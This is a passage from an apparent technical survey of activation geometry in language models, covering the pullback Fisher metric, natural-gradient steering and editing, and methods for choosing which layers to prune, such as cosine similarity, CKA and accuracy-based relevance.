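$$\log\frac{1+e^{z+\delta}}{1+e^{z}}-p\,\delta\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

There is no term proportional to δ, because the divergence is zero at δ = 0 and positive on either side. The factor p(1 − p) is the Fisher information. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25, so a step of 0.1 in z gives a divergence of about 0.00125 nats. At p = 0.99 the same step gives only about 0.00005 nats, because the probabilities barely change when the model is nearly certain.

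With a full vocabulary, each token a has an output vector $w_a$, and its logit is the inner product of $w_a$ with the model's last activation. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the metric for this case. The gradient of $\log p_a$ with respect to the last activation is $w_a-\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average output vector weighted by the current probabilities. Averaging the products of these gradients gives

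$$H=\sum_a p_a\,(w_a-\bar w)(w_a-\bar w)^\top=\mathrm{Cov}_p(w)$$

So H is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current prediction. A step changes the prediction a lot if it raises the logits of some plausible tokens relative to others, and not at all if it raises every logit equally.

At an earlier layer, one also needs the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the last activation with respect to the hidden one. A small step δh at the hidden layer becomes Jδh at the end, so

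$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+\delta h})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h,\qquad G=J^\top HJ$$

The matrix G is the pullback Fisher metric. For example, suppose two equally likely tokens have output vectors that differ by (1, 0), and the later layers turn a small step (a, b) into (2a + b, 3b). Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate changes the output by 0.005 nats, and the same step along the second changes it by 0.00125 nats. The step (0.1, −0.2) leaves the output unchanged because the effects of its two components cancel. G is therefore not strictly a metric, since it can give zero distance between different activations.

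For a layer with 4,096 neurons, G has almost 17 million entries, so researchers usually avoid writing it out. To multiply G by a vector, they propagate the vector forward through the derivatives of the later layers, multiply by H, and propagate the result back through the same derivatives.

The eigenvalues of G vary widely in trained models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *FishBack* that in GPT-2 Small they fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) moved activations by equal distances along the most sensitive directions and along the rest. Moving them along the sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below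 the number of neurons.

### Chentsov's theorem

Many formulas could measure the distance between two nearby probability distributions. The mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, only the Fisher metric ignores a certain kind of irrelevant detail. Suppose that whenever a model outputs "yes", someone tosses a coin and writes either "yes, heads" or "yes, tails". The coin adds no information about the model, and anyone can undo the split by crossing out the result of the toss. Chentsov required distances to stay the same under every such split. If u is a small change in the probabilities, its squared length must then be a constant times

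$$\sum_a \frac{u_a^2}{p_a}$$

For a model that gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, moving 0.01 of probability from "no" to "yes" has a squared Fisher length of 0.0004. If a coin toss splits one of the answers into two equally likely outcomes, the probabilities become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The squared Fisher length of the same change is still 0.0004, but the ordinary squared distance falls from 0.0002 to 0.00015.

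The proof starts from the uniform distribution, which treats all outcomes alike, so the squared length must be a constant times $\sum_a u_a^2$. Splitting every outcome into the same number of equal parts relates the constants for different numbers of outcomes. Splitting also reduces uneven distributions to uniform ones. For example, if the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, dividing the second outcome into three equal parts gives four equally likely outcomes. This proves the formula for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest.

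The theorem justifies the Fisher metric only if this invariance is all we require of a metric. If "large" and "purple" are equally probable, then moving a little probability from "big" to either of them has the same Fisher length, even though "large" is nearly a synonym of "big". A Wasserstein distance could assign the two changes different lengths, but it requires a distance between tokens.

### Are activation distances arbitrary?

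Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives a stronger reason to measure distance through the output. Suppose the early layers of a network compute an activation h and the later layers compute g(h). If the early layers instead produce Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and the later layers first apply $A^{-1}$, every output stays the same, but the distances between activations can change. For example, if A multiplies one neuron's value by 10, the later layers divide it by 10, and two inputs that used to differ by 1 in that neuron now differ by 10.

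The Fisher metric compensates for this by becoming $A^{-\top}GA^{-1}$, so the step that is now ten times as long has the same Fisher length as before. A network's behaviour therefore determines the distances between its outputs but not between its activations. Nearly every measure in the earlier sections, including CKA and the Wasserstein distance between two layers, can change while the network's behaviour stays the same.

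However, training is not necessarily equally likely to produce all the coordinates a network could have used. Weight decay favours some choices of A over others, because they need smaller weights. Nonlinear neurons act on one coordinate at a time, and the normalisation step in a transformer divides by the ordinary length of an activation. Stretching the residual stream would require a different normalisation step, so the altered network might no longer be a standard transformer. Kornblith and colleagues' objection that invertible linear changes affect training applies here too.

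Picozzi's own data support this reply. Applying a separate random invertible matrix to each model's middle-layer activations lowered the CKA between models by 10%, the overlap of nearest neighbours by 15% and the agreement between cosine distances by up to 28%. If training had chosen coordinates at random, scrambling them again should have made little difference. Picozzi accepts that models' activations can converge, but treats this as an empirical fact about training that the models' behaviour doesn't guarantee.

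### Predicted and measured output change

Picozzi tested the formula for G by adding small steps to the activations of 11 models at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. The models came from six families and had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The predictions used no fitted constant.

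That is a good check on the calculation, but it isn't a finding about language models, because the formula is a Taylor expansion and has to work for any smooth network if the steps are small enough.

A harder test used edits whose size came from the model's own activations. Picozzi made 303 edits, each removing one feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in layer 12 of Pythia-410M. The change in output predicted by the metric had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured change, an improvement on the strength of the feature's activation, which already did well with a correlation of 0.896.

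Using G to predict the effect of a removal doesn't obviously improve on measuring it directly, since both take about as much computation as one run of the later layers. The metric is more useful for searching among thousands of possible directions, which are too many to test one by one.

### Agreement between models

The Fisher metric also gives a distance between predictions that are far apart. Adding up the lengths of many tiny steps along the shortest path from p to q gives

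$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_a\sqrt{p_a\,q_a}$$

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and π for predictions with no tokens in common. With two tokens, a 50/50 prediction and a 99/1 prediction are 1.37 apart.

Picozzi gave the same 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia to ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, and calculated, for each model, the distance between every pair of its predictions. The rank correlation between two models' distances measures how much they agree on which contexts are close together, even if their vocabularies differ. Over 29 pairs of models with different tokenizers and from different families, this correlation averaged 0.88. The same comparison using cosine distances between activations gave 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for last layers. Calibrating by shuffling, as Gröger and colleagues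 do, barely changed the 0.88.

Models that predict the same text well can't make very different predictions, so we should expect their outputs to agree closely. Picozzi proves that the distances converge as the models' errors shrink. The agreement therefore shows mainly that training worked. It shows little about how the models compute, because comparing outputs doesn't involve a hidden layer.

Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of invented languages. Changing the language changed the output geometry by more than 99% of the expected amount, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. But all the networks had learned their language accurately, so those trained on the same language could differ little in output geometry.

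The size of the gap between outputs and activations also depends on the score. Picozzi compared three scores on 160 contexts generated from templates.

| Score | Outputs | Middle-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.935 | 0.755 |
| Linear CKA | 0.975 | 0.935 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.778 | 0.710 |

Outputs agree more on all three measures, but the gap is much smaller with CKA and nearest neighbours. The choice of the Fisher metric seems to matter even less. In another of Picozzi's comparisons, agreement was 0.952 with Fisher distances, 0.947 with Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence), 0.935 with total variation and 0.892 with ordinary distances between probabilities. Most of the benefit comes from comparing outputs, and any reasonable distance provides much of it.

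### Changing behaviour at the lowest cost

Suppose someone wants to edit an activation so that a score rises by b, where the score might be the log-odds of a true answer over a false one. If q is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, a small step δ raises the score by $q^\top\delta$. The ordinary, or Euclidean, choice is to move along q. The step that changes the prediction least is instead

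$$\delta^*=\frac{b\,G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1}q}$$

which points along the natural gradient. For example, let G have 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let q = (1, 1) and b = 0.1. The Euclidean step is (0.05, 0.05) and costs 0.00505 nats. The natural-gradient step is about (0.001, 0.099), almost entirely in the insensitive direction, and costs 0.0002 nats, about 25 times less.

In practice G is too close to singular to invert reliably, so Picozzi uses G + αI, where I is the identity matrix and α is typically 1% of G's largest eigenvalue. This damping makes the step depend on the coordinates again, because I measures ordinary distance. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and used a new identity matrix, the resulting step had a median relative error of 1.23, so the error was typically longer than the step. Transforming the original identity matrix along with everything else avoided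 the problem. The method is therefore consistent, but it starts from the activation coordinates, which are arbitrary according to the argument above. Picozzi acknowledges that this starting point is a modelling choice.

The metric also predicts the natural-gradient step's advantage over the Euclidean step. In 3,515 measurements on the same 11 models, the measured advantage was typically 0.967 times the predicted one. On average, the advantage was nearly twelvefold at a quarter of the model's depth and less than sevenfold at three quarters. The measured advantage fell further below the prediction as the edits grew, to 0.755 times the predicted value at the largest of three edit sizes.

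For small enough steps, the natural gradient will necessarily do best when methods are compared by KL divergence, because it is designed to minimise that divergence (apart from the damping). Tests with larger changes or stronger baselines are more informative, and Picozzi's main comparisons at equal intended effect are of this kind.

| Task | Baseline | Unintended output change, baseline relative to Fisher method |
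|---|---|---|
| Steering over many small steps, 16 models | Euclidean gradient, also updated at each step | 11 to 127 times |
| Making a chat model less sycophantic | Euclidean gradient | 8 to 74 times |
| Editing 30 facts in GPT-2 | Euclidean edit | 10.6 times |
| Editing 100 facts in GPT-2-XL | Euclidean edit | 4.2 times |
| Editing 100 facts in GPT-2-XL | Unpreconditioned edit, which doesn't use the metric | 1.4 times |
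| Fine-tuning Pythia-410M | Adam, a standard optimizer | 60 to 250 times |
| Fine-tuning Pythia-70M | Tuned AdamW with a penalty on output change | 1.57 times |

The last two rows differ in both model size and baseline, but they suggest that the Fisher method loses much of its advantage when the competing method also tries to preserve the model's predictions. On the smaller model, Picozzi found no support for a broader claim that the Fisher method better preserves the model's capabilities.

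Lower KL divergence may not make a difference that users would notice. On one chat model, the Euclidean method caused 36 to 50 times as much off-target change as the Fisher method, but a 20-question multiple-choice test showed no difference between them. A test that short could easily miss a small difference. Picozzi also tried a version of contrastive activation addition that averages gradients over examples, whereas the usual method takes the difference between mean activations. This version often failed to reach the target. The steering comparisons don't include prompting, which Orgad and colleagues recommend as a baseline.

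To test whether an edit works on new prompts, Picozzi calculated a single steering vector from four prompts, used four others to define the metric, and applied the vector to eight new ones. The average effect on the new prompts was in the right direction in all 24 settings across four models. On text that continued the prompts defining the metric, the Euclidean vector caused 2.9 to 6.3 times as much change as the Fisher vector. But this test favours the Fisher vector, because those prompts had shaped it. The intended effects were also small. The weakest average effect on new prompts was 0.013 nats, which raises the odds of the preferred answer by about 1.3%.

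Similar caution applies to the editing results. On the CounterFact benchmark, which tests whether an edit still works when the prompt is paraphrased and leaves related facts unchanged, the Fisher method scored 100 on GPT-2-XL, compared with 85.8 for ROME and 70.8 for MEMIT, which edit the model's weights. However, Picozzi's system changes the model only when the prompt contains the name of the fact's subject. This rule activated on just 0.2% of the prompts about related facts, which can account for most of the apparent precision. It also recognises only 32% of the subjects' alternative names. Picozzi therefore presents these scores as context and relies on the 30 edits to GPT-2, where both methods used the same rule and the Fisher edit had the lower cost every time.

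### What the metric leaves out

G describes the effect of small steps from one activation. Suppose a two-token model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%, and an edit reduces this to 1%. The formula, using G at the starting activation, predicts a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, but the true value is 4.5. A model can therefore appear insensitive in every direction just because it is confident. Picozzi derives the next term in the expansion, which depends partly on how the later layers curve, but even with this term the expansion is accurate only near the starting point.

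The metric also doesn't indicate whether a step makes the prediction better or worse. It assigns the same length to δ and −δ, whereas a model's loss usually rises in one direction and falls in the other. In the two-token example with p = 0.5, a step of 0.1 towards the correct token lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats to first order, and the curvature term adds back only 0.00125 nats. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same imbalance in language models, where the gradient alone predicted changes in the ordinary loss almost as well as the gradient and G together. G predicted well how far the output moved from the model's original prediction, provided the steps were large enough to measure reliably.

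In its usual form, G measures only effects on the next-token prediction. A direction that stores a name the model will need three sentences later may have almost no length under the metric, in which case an edit that erases the name would look harmless. Picozzi's tests on continuations add up the changes over several tokens, but the metric that guided those edits was still computed at the end of each prompt.

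Mudarisov and colleagues extend G in a different way, to the activations of all earlier tokens. For each token s they add up the diagonal entries of its own block of G:

$$\kappa_s=\mathrm{tr}(G_{ss})$$

The Fisher information metric for a token's activation at a hidden layer measures how sensitive one chosen prediction is to changes in that activation. It is zero if attention provides no route from the token to the prediction. When used to decide which token updates a model could skip, it did far better than choosing at random, but only about as well as attention weights, which are easier to obtain.

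Their other applications had mixed results. Using G to decide how strongly to compress each layer helped several small and medium-sized models, but helped some of the Llama and Gemma models less. They also added a penalty based on G while training compressed models to imitate the originals, and its effect depended on the training objective, as these comparisons of perplexity (a measure of prediction error) show.

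| Training objective | Comparisons in which the penalty helped | Average reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 8 of 14 | −38.4 (worse) |
| Reverse KL | 9 of 14 | 21.3 |
| Skew KL | 10 of 14 | 59.3 |

Finally, G depends only on the current activation and the layers after it. If a lookup table replaced all the earlier layers and supplied the same activation, G would be identical. G can therefore show which changes to an activation would affect the output, but not how the network computed that activation.

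### Computed geometry and borrowed language

Picozzi, Mudarisov and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all calculate the metric in real models and check its predictions against changes in output. Other papers use the metric mainly for theory. Mabrok develops a theory in which a finite vocabulary divides a continuous space of meanings into regions, and tests predictions about the space's dimension, its curvature and how much of it lies near the boundaries between tokens. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) uses the Fisher metric on the last activation in a general account of training, expressed in category theory.

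In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) define the pullback metric in full but state that it is "not computed or used in our experiments". They studied 844 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the dimension and curvature of a layer's activations helped predict how quickly reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew. They measured both properties with ordinary Euclidean distances, so their results provide no evidence about the Fisher metric, which they mention as motivation and a direction for future work.

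Di Sipio (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Training through Information Geometry and Quantum Metrics*, compares the Fisher metric to the curvature of spacetime in general relativity. In this analogy, words with related meanings seem to attract one another because of an underlying curvature, as planets do. This metric concerns changes to a model's weights during training, so it differs from G at a hidden layer. Di Sipio also compares neural networks to quantum systems, but calls this comparison a "productive metaphor" and leaves the experiments to future work.

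## Removing layers that appear redundant

If a layer barely changes its input, the model can probably do without it. If we delete layer $l$ from a residual network, the next layer receives $x^{(l)}$ instead of $x^{(l)}+f^{(l)}(x^{(l)})$. When the two are nearly equal, the later layers should behave almost as before, so the model should be smaller and faster and perform nearly as well.

### Ranking layers by how little they change

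The usual score is one minus the cosine of the angle between a token's activation before and after the layer, averaged over the tokens of some sample texts:

$$s_l=\mathrm{mean}\left(1-\frac{x^{(l)}\cdot x^{(l+1)}}{\lVert x^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(l+1)}\rVert}\right)$$

A layer's score is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations entering and leaving it. A layer that moves (10, 0) to (10, 1) scores 0.005, and one that moves it to (0, 10) scores 1. The layers with the lowest scores are removed first. Two papers first circulated in 2024 popularized the method. In *ShortGPT*, Men and colleagues scored single layers this way. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues compared the activations entering and leaving runs of consecutive layers and deleted the run with the smallest angle between them.

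CKA can replace cosine similarity. One computes it for each pair of adjacent layers and deletes the second layer of the pair with the highest score.

In early work, Gromov and colleagues removed about half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, although its mathematics got worse (as described by Csordás, Manning and Potts in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025). In *SimDiff* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used Men and colleagues' method to delete a quarter of Llama 2 7B, and the model kept 88% of its average score on ten benchmarks. That percentage overstates how much ability the model kept, because the scores include points earned by guessing. On one test with three possible answers, the model scored 33.0% both before and after the deletion.

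The method is also unpredictable. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing six layers lowered the average score on another set of tests from 62.8% to 52.8%, and removing eight lowered it to 36.8%.

### A small change that decides the answer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer can be indispensable even if it barely changes its input. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any score ε above zero, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly and has a middle layer whose cosine score is ε, the lowest in the network. Deleting that layer makes every answer wrong.

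A simplified version of their construction needs only three blocks. Every activation starts at (0, 1, 0), and the model outputs "yes" if the first coordinate ends up larger than the second.

| Block | What it does | Result | Cosine score | Result if block 2 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
| 2 | adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | – |
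| 3 | adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |

Block 2 makes by far the smallest change, but without it block 3 has nothing to amplify and the answer becomes "no". Blocks 1 and 3 score high mainly because of the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer. The other measures wouldn't reliably show that block 2 is necessary. CKA is unaffected when a layer adds the same vector to every input. The Fisher metric accounts for the later layers, but at (1, 1, 100) the model gives "yes" a probability close to 1, so the metric registers almost no effect from a small step.

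A constructed network shows that such a layer is possible, but not how often the problem arises in practice. To find out, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously needed. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, because deleting a layer that makes larger changes should lose more accuracy, but the score accounts for only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation (the squared correlations).

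They also report that the cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, only slightly better than the 96.4% expected from a random ordering of 28 layers. Exact ranks are a severe test when several layers matter about equally. The cosine made substantial errors in 53.6% of cases.

OLMo's layer 16 is the clearest example. It is one of the less relevant layers by cosine score, but deleting it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, fell to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to amplification by later layers, as in the three-block example.

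Experiments on robots provide more direct evidence of amplification. In *AutoPruner*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They bypassed one layer at a time and measured how far the activations deviated, both right after the bypass and at the point where the model reads out its action. The deviation at the readout tracked the change in the robot's action even after they controlled for the initial deviation, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.86. The initial deviation tracked that change much less closely after they controlled for the deviation at the readout. This is expected, since the readout comes just before the action, but the cosine and adjacent-layer CKA measure something closer to the initial deviation.

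### Deletion by CKA

Lin and colleagues also tested CKA. In StarVLA, one of their three models, layer 6 had a CKA of 0.9986 with its neighbour, which made it the first candidate for deletion. But bypassing it changed the robot's actions a lot, and deleting it alone brought the success rate below 90%. Layer 0 of another model, FastWAM, was similarly sensitive, despite a CKA of 0.9995.

As an alternative, they ranked layers by how much the model's actions changed when each one was bypassed, averaged over a small set of inputs. This takes one pass over the inputs for the intact model and one for each bypassed layer, with no robot simulation. They then used each method to choose eight layers to delete, and ran 200 simulated trials without retraining.

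| Success rate after deleting eight layers (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks | FastWAM, object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change in action | 72 | 53 |
| Highest CKA | 44 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 35 |

CKA clearly beat random deletion on one model but did clearly worse on the other, FastWAM. Each random result comes from a single draw, so another draw might have changed which method did better. However, the robot failed every time after CKA's chosen layers were deleted from FastWAM, and that result doesn't depend on the random draw. CKA had one advantage on the long tasks, where it allowed one more deletion than the action-based ranking before success fell below 90%.

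The results are just as mixed for models that answer questions about pictures. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, deleted layers from two sizes of Qwen3-VL and briefly fine-tuned the pruned models. They compared choosing layers by CKA with choosing them at random and by the cosine score computed on mathematical prompts. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographed homework problems.

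| Model and share of layers removed | CKA | Cosine on maths prompts | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 10% | 16.0 | 28.2 | 17.1 |
| 2 billion parameters, 25% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 billion parameters, 40% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, 10% | 40.2 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| 4 billion parameters, 25% | 12.4 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| 4 billion parameters, 40% | 3.7 | 9.8 | 5.5 |

The intact models scored 40.5% and 50.8%. At the lightest deletion, CKA was the best of the six methods on the larger model and the worst on the smaller one. Cosine similarity did much better than chance on the smaller model but slightly worse than random deletion on the larger one. None of the methods worked at 40% deletion.

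CKA was at a disadvantage here because Khaki and colleagues computed it from only nine vectors, each an average over one type of prompt. With nine inputs and an effective dimension of 20, even unrelated layers would score about 0.69 by the approximation given earlier. More inputs might improve the ranking, but they wouldn't solve the problem of small changes that later layers amplify.

CKA can also compare a pruned model with the original. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, removed half the layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 4B. Accuracy collapsed, but the remaining layers' activations, averaged over the tokens of each question, still had high CKA with those of the intact models. On ARC-Challenge, the last layer of the pruned Llama 3 was most similar to layer 24 of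 the original's 32, so by this measure the pruned model still reached a late stage of processing.

The result depends on which token is compared. At the token where the model gives its answer, the last layer of the shortened Llama 3 most resembled layer 9 of the original, so CKA did detect a loss when Shi and colleagues applied it there. Even at that token, it failed for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene. Similarity stayed high although accuracy was at chance. The original Llama 2 had also done very poorly on HellaSwag, so the shortened model could closely resemble it and still fail the test.

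### Measuring accuracy after deletion

Hinostroza and colleagues propose skipping the geometry and deleting each layer to see what happens. If Acc is the intact model's accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer l, and r the accuracy of guessing, the layer's relevance is

$$1-\frac{\max(\mathrm{Acc}_{-l}-r,\,0)}{\mathrm{Acc}-r}$$

provided the intact model does better than guessing. If deleting a layer takes accuracy from 80% to 36% on questions with four options, the relevance is 1 − 11/55 = 0.8. The value is negative when the model improves without the layer.

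By this standard, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Deleting OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions and by about 1% on programming ones. Cosine scores look much the same on every dataset, and *What Matters in Transformers* (He and colleagues, 2024) had concluded from this that the same layers are dispensable for every task. Gromov and colleagues' finding that reasoning needs nearly all the layers also looks weaker, because Llama 3 8B stayed above 75% on HellaSwag when Hinostroza and colleagues removed 22% of its layers, choosing them by their effect on accuracy.

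The accuracy test takes more computing time than the cosine because it needs one pass over the sample texts per layer, while the cosine needs one pass for all the layers together. Removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B, with the scores recomputed after each deletion, took about 9 minutes on average with the cosine and 4.6 hours with the accuracy test. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model with the accuracy test would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two high-end processors, depending on the dataset. That is a long time for an experiment, but not for preparing a model that many people will use for months.

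One experiment compared several ways of choosing which quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers to remove, without any retraining. The first column of results is for layers chosen separately for each of eight tests, using that test's training questions. The second is for layers chosen once, using a mixture.

| How the layers were chosen | Average accuracy, separate choices (%) | Average accuracy, one choice (%) |
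|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Accuracy after deletion | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Cosine before and after the layer | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Cosine between original and new outputs | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| Divergence between original and new output probabilities | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Perplexity after deletion | 54.9 | 47.1 |

The third and lower rows show that measuring the output doesn't always work better than measuring the geometry. Three methods that delete each layer and look at the output did worse than the simple cosine, even though they take about as long as the accuracy test. Measuring the output helped when the measure was accuracy on questions like those in the final test. With unsuitable questions, the advantage disappears. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, the average fell to 50.2%, whereas the cosine gave about 60% whatever texts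 they used.

Fine-tuning after removal narrows the differences further. With a quarter of the layers gone, the choice of method hardly mattered, and even random deletion was competitive. With half of them gone, models scored 42.2 when the accuracy test chose the layers to remove, 31.2 when the cosine did, and 20.5 with random deletion, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. So the cosine carries some information about which layers to keep, but that information matters most when many layers are removed.

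In an extreme example of recovery, Lin and colleagues removed eight layers from OpenVLA-OFT in two ways. Removing the eight layers to which the robot's actions were least sensitive left a success rate of 85.8%, while removing layers 4 to 11 left 13.8%. After the same retraining, the rates were 91.6% and 92.8%. The second model's small lead after retraining is within the margin of error, but the closing of the 72-point gap is not. Even directly testing the damage from removing layers can therefore be a poor way to predict which shortened model will be better after retraining.

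### Adding the length of the step

The cosine ignores length, so a layer that moves (10, 0) to (20, 0) gets a score of zero. Removing that layer can still change the direction of a later result. If the next layer adds (0, 10), the result is (20, 10) with the first layer and (10, 10) without it.

SimDiff therefore combines the cosine score s with a measure D of the size of the layer's step:

$$I=\alpha\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{s}{2}$$

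In one version, D is the average squared length of the step, which gives great weight to occasional large changes. In the other, D is the average absolute change per neuron. In the first version, the exponential maps large values of D to nearly the same number. Layers with squared steps of 10 and 20 get first terms that differ by less than 0.00005, so their ranking can still depend on the cosine.

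The addition helps most where the cosine alone performs very badly. It raised the average score from 36.8% to 49.0% with eight layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B, but even the best version gained less than 0.3 points with four or six removed. On Mistral 7B with 12 layers removed, perplexity was 1,833 for the cosine alone, 1,131 with squared steps and 48 with absolute changes.

The main result on Llama 2 7B is less convincing. Chen and colleagues report that SimDiff kept 91% of the model's performance, compared with 88% for cosine similarity alone. That lead comes entirely from one yes-or-no test. The intact model scored 37.5% on it, below the 50% expected from guessing, and SimDiff's version scored 60.6%. On the other nine tests, cosine similarity alone did about one point better on average.

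SimDiff also relies on the model's output, not only on geometry. Chen and colleagues choose the weight α by deleting layers under different values and keeping the value that gives the lowest perplexity on 100 passages. Some of the improvement over the cosine method, which has no such check on the output, may come from this step.

### What the later layers contribute

Similarity rankings often pick layers for removal from the second half of a language model. Csordás and colleagues studied why these layers change the residual stream so little, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. They divided the length of the vector each layer adds by the length of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers.

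The architecture partly explains this. Each layer normalises its input, so at the start of training all layers add vectors of about the same length, while the stream they add to keeps growing. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay discourages that. A useful late layer therefore tends to look less important than a useful early one. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was also close to 1 at almost every depth, so a cosine ranking relies on small differences.

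The additions also changed direction around the middle. After the first few layers, those in the first half mostly pointed against the existing stream, partly erasing it, while those in the second half reinforced it.

To see what the small additions do, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's own addition changed, relative to its normal length. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' additions considerably, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. When they skipped a late layer only for the earlier tokens of a text, the predictions for the following tokens barely changed. But late layers mattered about as much as early ones for the token the model was about to predict.

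The geometry shows that the later layers make only small additions, but it can't show whether these layers do anything useful. The interventions suggest that they contribute to the current prediction, largely independently of one another, and that little else depends on what they add. That may explain why deleting layers harms performance much more in mathematics than on multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice answer needs one prediction that puts a few options in the right order, whereas a written solution needs hundreds of good predictions. If each of 200 tokens has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%.

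The measurements use the largest effect over all tokens and problems, so a layer that matters for one token in a hundred counts as important, whereas an average would make it look dispensable. The pattern also isn't universal. Qwen3 32B used all its layers, and its early layers contributed less than its late ones.

Shi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from multiple-choice questions. They used the logit lens to compare the scores of the correct option and its strongest rival at every layer. The correct option took the lead around layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and around layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3 4B. Deleting layers after this point did little harm, but deleting earlier ones as well caused performance to collapse. The later the lead appeared, the fewer layers a model could lose, with a correlation of −0.96 across only three models. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the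 exact layer where the lead appears may partly reflect the lens. Deleting individual layers still supports the general location. Llama 3's accuracy on HellaSwag was 47.4% without layer 17 and 71.9% without layer 19.

Shi and colleagues used the cosine to choose which layers to delete, restarting when accuracy fell suddenly. They removed 11 layers from layer 18 onwards before reaching layer 17, and the model collapsed when they removed that layer too. The cosine ranked the layers sensibly in this case, but the score did not indicate where to stop.

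### Training layers to be removable

In *LaCoOT*, Quétu, Liao and colleagues train the network so that some of its blocks become redundant, whereas the methods above look for redundant layers in a network that is already trained. They add a term to the training loss, equal to λ times the average Wasserstein distance between the layer clouds entering and leaving each block. The distance is measured along the single direction in which the two clouds differ most. After training, they delete the block with the smallest distance, check the accuracy, and repeat until accuracy has dropped by more than a set limit.

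Suppose two blocks each shift a cloud by 1, and the answer depends only on the total shift of 2. Both blocks are needed, however redundancy is measured. But a network whose first block shifts the cloud by 2 and whose second block does nothing gives the same answers, and its second block can be deleted. Finding redundant blocks in a trained network requires a measure that predicts the effect of deleting a block. If redundancy is instead created during training, the measure only has to be one that training can reduce without hurting accuracy, and a block with a very low value has to be safe to delete.

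LaCoOT penalises the sum of the distances, which is 2 in both networks, so it doesn't discourage the second arrangement. The least-action training described earlier penalises the sum of the squared steps, which is 2 in the first network and 4 in the second, so it would favour the first, where neither block can be removed.

Tests by Quétu and colleagues show how different the two tasks are. In a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, deleting blocks by Wasserstein distance could do worse than deleting them at random. Training with the penalty at λ = 5 made the network more redundant, and the same rule then halved its computation with almost no loss of accuracy. This also beat pruning the ordinary network by repeatedly deleting the block whose removal hurt accuracy least.

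| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training, all blocks | LaCoOT, blocks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 91.8 | 91.0 |
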